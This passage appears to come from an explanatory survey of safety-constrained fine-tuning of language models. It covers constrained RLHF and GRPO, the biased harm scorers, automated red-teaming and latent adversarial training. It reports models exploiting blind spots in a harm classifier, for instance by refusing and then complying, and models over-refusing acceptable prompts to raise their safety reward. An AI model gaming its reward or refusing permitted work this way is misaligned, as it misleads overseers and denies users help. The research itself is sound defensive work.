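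In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. When a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to classify sentiment, its share of harmful responses rose from 35% to 55% under ordinary fine-tuning but was 34% with the constraint. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share was 79% before fine-tuning, 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with the constraint. The constraint limits how much less safe a model can become, so a model that starts out unsafe can remain unsafe. The constraint can also slow learning. On school mathematics, the Qwen model reached 27% accuracy with it and 63% without it.

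*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Its method, RAD, sorts both sets of costs, compares them rank by rank, and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. The paper reports less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, with similar helpfulness. But as written, the constraint counts improvements and ignores ranks that get worse. With policy B as the reference, policy A gets credit for an average improvement of 2.8 because seven of its costs are lower by 4, even though three answers have become harmful. RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs, and if only the worst 30% counted, A would get no credit.

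### When the multiplier has no effect

Many recent methods use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which needs no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The division can cancel the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities $p$ of 0.2 and 0.6, and each one's score is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Both scores differ from their mean by $0.2(1+\lambda)$, which is also their standard deviation, so dividing gives $+1$ and $-1$ for any $\lambda$.

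Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. To solve it, they standardise the reward and the cost separately and only then multiply the cost by $\lambda$.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) observed the problem in a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. With ordinary GRPO, the multiplier for harm rose above 3, but 10.2% of the responses to test prompts were still harmful, more than the 8.9% for a model trained without a limit on harm.

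A second problem is that the scoring model can be biased. If it overestimates a rate by $b$, a multiplier that enforces a limit of $\varepsilon$ holds the true rate at $\varepsilon - b$. Han set two limits of 10%, one on harmful answers to harmful prompts and one on refusals of acceptable prompts. The scoring model overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the second limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The model was refusing only about 2% of acceptable prompts, but the multiplier for refusals kept rising and pushed it to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

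Han corrected the scores using a sample of responses labelled by another model. With separate standardisation, harmful responses fell to 7.6% before this correction and 4.8% after it. The correction also raised refusals of acceptable prompts from 2.7% to 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for the model without limits. The error in the harm score changed as the model learned, so the labelled sample has to include responses from different stages of training.

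### Training that exploits the harm score

If a scoring model misses some kinds of harm, training can make those kinds more common. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured this for Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. A second judge, not used in training, identified harmful responses to which Jev had assigned a very low probability of harm. The study used Jev's score as a reward rather than a constrained cost, but a cost model with the same errors would create the same incentive.

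The result depended on how they turned the score into a reward. When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, this undetected harm fell in all 11 training runs, from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run. When the reward was 1 for any probability below 50% and 0 otherwise, undetected harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no reward often gives GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. With that reward, all eight sampled responses earned the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability.

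An ordinary safety test would not have shown the increase. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the model trained with the yes-or-no reward gave harmful answers to about 16% of prompts, down from 29% before training.

Another experiment used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to supply the reward. In one of two runs, undetected harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to one outside judge, but did not rise according to another. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for.

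These figures come from AI judges, which may overstate the problem. Human annotators checked a sample from two runs with the probability reward and judged only 13% of the flagged responses harmful, though they often disagreed. The human check did not cover the yes-or-no reward or WildGuard. A stronger judge may not solve the problem. Of ten responses that Jev had passed but humans finally labelled harmful, two frontier models caught only one.

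A model can also earn a high safety score by refusing too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies refusals of harmless or ambiguous requests as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without doing the task. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for two runs of each kind. The last column covers acceptable prompts that look suspicious.

| Model | Reward for safety | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals of acceptable prompts |
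|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes-or-no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | probability, plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | before training | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | probability, plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

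The Qwen model became much safer on HarmBench, but in one run it refused more than three quarters of the acceptable prompts. The results also varied widely between seeds.

### Searching for harmful prompts

All the tests above use a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can search for new ones. This search is harder than the one for the car's sensor errors because text is discrete. An adversary can add 0.1 m to a distance reading and see how the cost changes, but can't change a token by a small amount in the same way. Even trying every change to a single token in a 20-token prompt requires testing two million prompts.

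A second language model can act as the adversary. The log-probability form of the policy gradient can train this attacker even though text has no derivative, because it needs only a score for each prompt the attacker writes. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker's reward rises as the defender model's response gets closer to a maximally harmful answer, and the defender trains to lower that reward. Some attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

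The attacker can also exploit its reward, for example by including harmful text in the prompt and asking only for a translation. The response would be harmful but would give the user nothing new. *GPT-Red* therefore rejects such attacks, along with conversations no real user would plausibly have.

The defender could win by refusing everything. *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender together, adds a penalty for refusing safe requests. Its rewards come from a single safety classifier, so the defender can also improve its score by giving harmful responses that the classifier misses. As with the earlier adversaries, the attacker's failure to find a harmful prompt doesn't show that none exists.

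### Searching inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists, called *activations*. These numbers are continuous, so an adversary can use gradients to decide how to change them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that researchers first altered the numbers for the input tokens and later altered activations in the middle layers, which represent more abstract features.

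*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical version of this *latent adversarial training*. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activations for a harmful prompt $x$, $g_\theta$ the rest of the network, $y$ a harmless response and $\tilde y$ a harmful one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give a particular response. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|<6}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

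The inner search takes 16 gradient steps to find a change $\delta$ that makes the harmful response more likely and the harmless one less likely. The outer search then adjusts the network to reverse this effect while $\delta$ is still applied.

The bound on $\delta$ plays the same role as the limit on the car's sensor error, but it is harder to choose. Some changes to the activations within this bound may not correspond to any possible prompt, so training against them could make the model needlessly cautious. Real prompts may also shift the activations by more than the bound allows, and training doesn't cover those prompts.

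Searching for one particular harmful response may reveal only one kind of weakness. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead searches simultaneously for several changes that lead to different harmful behaviours from the same prompt.

Changing a model's activations can also help measure rare failures. Han and Lee and colleagues tested their models by always choosing the most probable next token, which gives one response per prompt. If users receive randomly sampled responses, a prompt that passes this test could still produce a harmful response one time in a thousand. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates such rates with importance sampling, using responses from a less safe version of the model made by shifting its activations.
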